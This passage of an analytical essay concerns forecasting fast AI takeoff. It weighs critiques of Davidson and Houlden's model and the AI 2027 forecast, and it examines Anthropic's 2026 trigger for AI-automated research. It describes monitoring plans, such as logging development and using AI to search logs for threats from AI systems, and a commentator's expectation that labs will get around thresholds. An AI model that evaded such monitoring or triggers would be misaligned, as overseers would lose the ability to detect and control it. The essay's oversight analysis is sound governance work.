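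Another difficulty, which Lempert and colleagues' definition doesn't mention, is that a policy can change the probabilities used to choose it. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' and governments' choices change the odds. Savage's theory assumes that the planner's action doesn't alter the probabilities. That is reasonable for a ministry that stockpiles medicine, but a government that limits the pace of AI development changes the chance of a fast takeoff. It therefore needs a separate forecast for each policy, which few published forecasts provide.

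So uncertainty about takeoff is deep on all three counts. The short horizon doesn't make takeoff much easier to forecast than a century of climate policy, because a lab that multiplied its research labor ten-thousandfold in a year would be as far outside existing data as most economies get in many decades. But the uncertainty is deeper for some questions than for others. Forecasters can reasonably give a single probability that AI will speed up one lab's research by a certain factor next quarter, because they have recent data and will soon see the result. They should give a range of probabilities for ten years of progress happening in one year.

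### When formality misleads

One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper argued that its statistics and equations were far more elaborate than the evidence for its inputs justified, and would lead busy readers to overestimate how much was known. One example was the estimate that fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning could make AI 3 to 30 times as efficient. Known physical limits hardly constrain this figure, and the critic asked why it shouldn't be 300 or 3 million. The critic also objected that much of the estimate of the initial speed-up came from guesses by five lab employees.

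Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because he estimated each input in several ways. Equations let other people change an assumption and see what follows. Since he was giving ranges anyway, running a simulation added no complexity, and without it he would have understood the implications of his guesses less well.

He also agreed that his range for the limits of software was too narrow, and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He removed the word "exactly" from an opening line about how big the explosion would be, and added warnings about guesswork. He said that an earlier draft had contained more caveats, but that reviewers had found them excessive.

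The equations let a reader trace how far the critic's complaint applies, which would be impossible in an essay without numbers. Davidson estimates that ten years of progress requires about ten factors of ten in efficiency, and his middle estimate of the distance to the limit is eleven. The paper's 18 percent chance of ten years of progress in one year therefore depends heavily on that disputed guess about the limit. Its 57 percent chance of three years of progress in one year depends on it much less. The critic is still right about the summary, where a reader sees the two percentages side by side and can't tell that the 57 percent figure is better supported.

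In December 2025, eight months after publishing the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar admission, adding a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They considered this unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The original forecast already showed signs of this. If superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, but the 80 percent interval ran from June 2027 to after 2100. They also gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. Probabilities based on this kind of judgment can be honest, but they have very little weight in Keynes's sense.

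People often drop caveats when they repeat a number. AP (2026) led its story on METR's assessment with the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Many readers will remember that figure but not how uncertain METR was about it.

### How to report a forecast

Readers are less likely to overlook uncertainty that is built into the forecast. The table, which uses invented numbers, divides the possibilities into three regimes, according to whether labor can replace compute and whether r is high enough for progress to accelerate.

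| Regime | Probability of the regime | Chance of fast takeoff within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits research (σ below 1) | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Labor can replace compute, but r is too low | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Labor can replace compute, and r is high enough | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Total | 100% | | 22.5% |

The full table lets readers substitute their own probabilities, which they can't do with the total alone. A reader who doubts that labor can replace compute can raise the first probability to 80 percent, shrink the other two in proportion, and get a total of 12 percent instead of 22.5 percent. The forecaster can also work out where the decision changes. On these numbers, the precaution is worth taking unless the reader is more than 71 percent sure that σ is below 1. That threshold is more useful to a ministry than the total, because the ministry can ask its own experts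 how likely σ is to be below 1.

The forecaster should then give the range across models next to the combined figure, because the combined figure alone hides the disagreement that the reader most needs to know about. A Bayesian reader can use the combined figure, and a reader who prefers sets of probabilities can use the range. The range is useful only if the forecaster names the models and explains why each one is credible, since under a cautious decision rule a carelessly chosen model at either end of the range can determine the decision.

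Labeling where each input came from also helps readers know which figure to distrust first. In Davidson and Houlden's paper, for example, the estimate of r starts from data, while the estimate of the distance to the limits of software comes mostly from guesses.

The forecast should also account for policy, because a probability that assumes no government intervenes will be wrong if one does, perhaps in response to the forecast. The forecaster should round the result, because even if the simulation produces 22.5 percent, nobody can distinguish that from 20 or 25 percent, and readers are less likely to mistake "between a fifth and a quarter" for a measurement.

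### Acting on a measurement instead of a prediction

The plan to prepare and wait for a sign works only if people can measure the sign. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes one such sign, a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

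Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest rate the company sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling that rate means growing about 81-fold a year. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

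Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats from people and from AI systems, and do ambitious security research. Such a trigger is useful because people who disagree about r can agree in advance on what to do. They don't have to accept or reject an extrapolation like Cotra's, in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds.

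People have found it hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR thought the July models might have crossed it, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its public share offering, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

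Measurement error is one reason for the confusion. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is read as a probability distribution, there is about a 40 percent chance that the pace has more than doubled, before allowing for other ways of analyzing the data. A trigger should therefore specify how sure the company has to be. "Act when there is at least a one in four chance that the pace has doubled" would have given a clear answer in November. This is still a probability, but it rests on much more data than a forecast of takeoff does.

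A second difficulty is deciding what caused a doubling. Anthropic's rule excludes doublings that come from more compute, but automation can lead to extra compute, as Tadepalli argues. Lorica argues that METR's findings make it more urgent for regulators to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

The third difficulty is that benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after the research is done. If the evidence arrives half a year after the research, a lab moving at twice the usual pace will have made a full year's ordinary progress by then, or ninefold growth in effective compute on the figures in Anthropic's example. At four times the usual pace, the unseen growth is 81-fold, so a late warning misses more growth in faster takeoffs, where warning matters most. Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration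 until after it had occurred.

Anthropic's rule deals with delay by letting the company act on what it expects, which is sensible but makes the rule depend on prediction again. METR saw forecasts for future models that Anthropic then redacted, so outsiders know the company's conclusion but can't check the reasons for it. A better remedy is to add earlier triggers for milder actions, which Anthropic suggests may be sensible. One possible trigger is the share of AI research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic this share rose from 1 percent to 26 percent in the five months to August 2026. It is a poor measure of speed, but it changes sooner than benchmark trends, and a false alarm does little harm if it leads only to closer monitoring.

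A trigger is also only useful if labs honor it when doing so is inconvenient. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety, partly because competitors would carry on. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded the doubling threshold after readers found it unclear, without significantly changing its substance. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, expects labs to change or get around a threshold if they cross it in a way that looks harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would rather they honored thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count.

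On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a pause on general release doesn't by itself slow research inside the company, where a takeoff would begin.

These weaknesses determine whether waiting for a sign is a good plan. In the ministry's example, the sign appeared in time in 80 percent of fast takeoffs, and preparing and waiting was the cheapest plan when the chance of a fast takeoff was between 8 and 34 percent. If the sign appears in time in only half of fast takeoffs, that range shrinks to between 12 and 17 percent. Above 17 percent, the ministry should buy the precaution at once.

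Outside measurement would make the sign more reliable. Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require the companies to report regular figures on the pace of progress and the extent of automation. Amodei writes that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Both also propose speed limits on AI progress. If such a limit were law, a lab that reached it could not redefine it or decide what should happen next.
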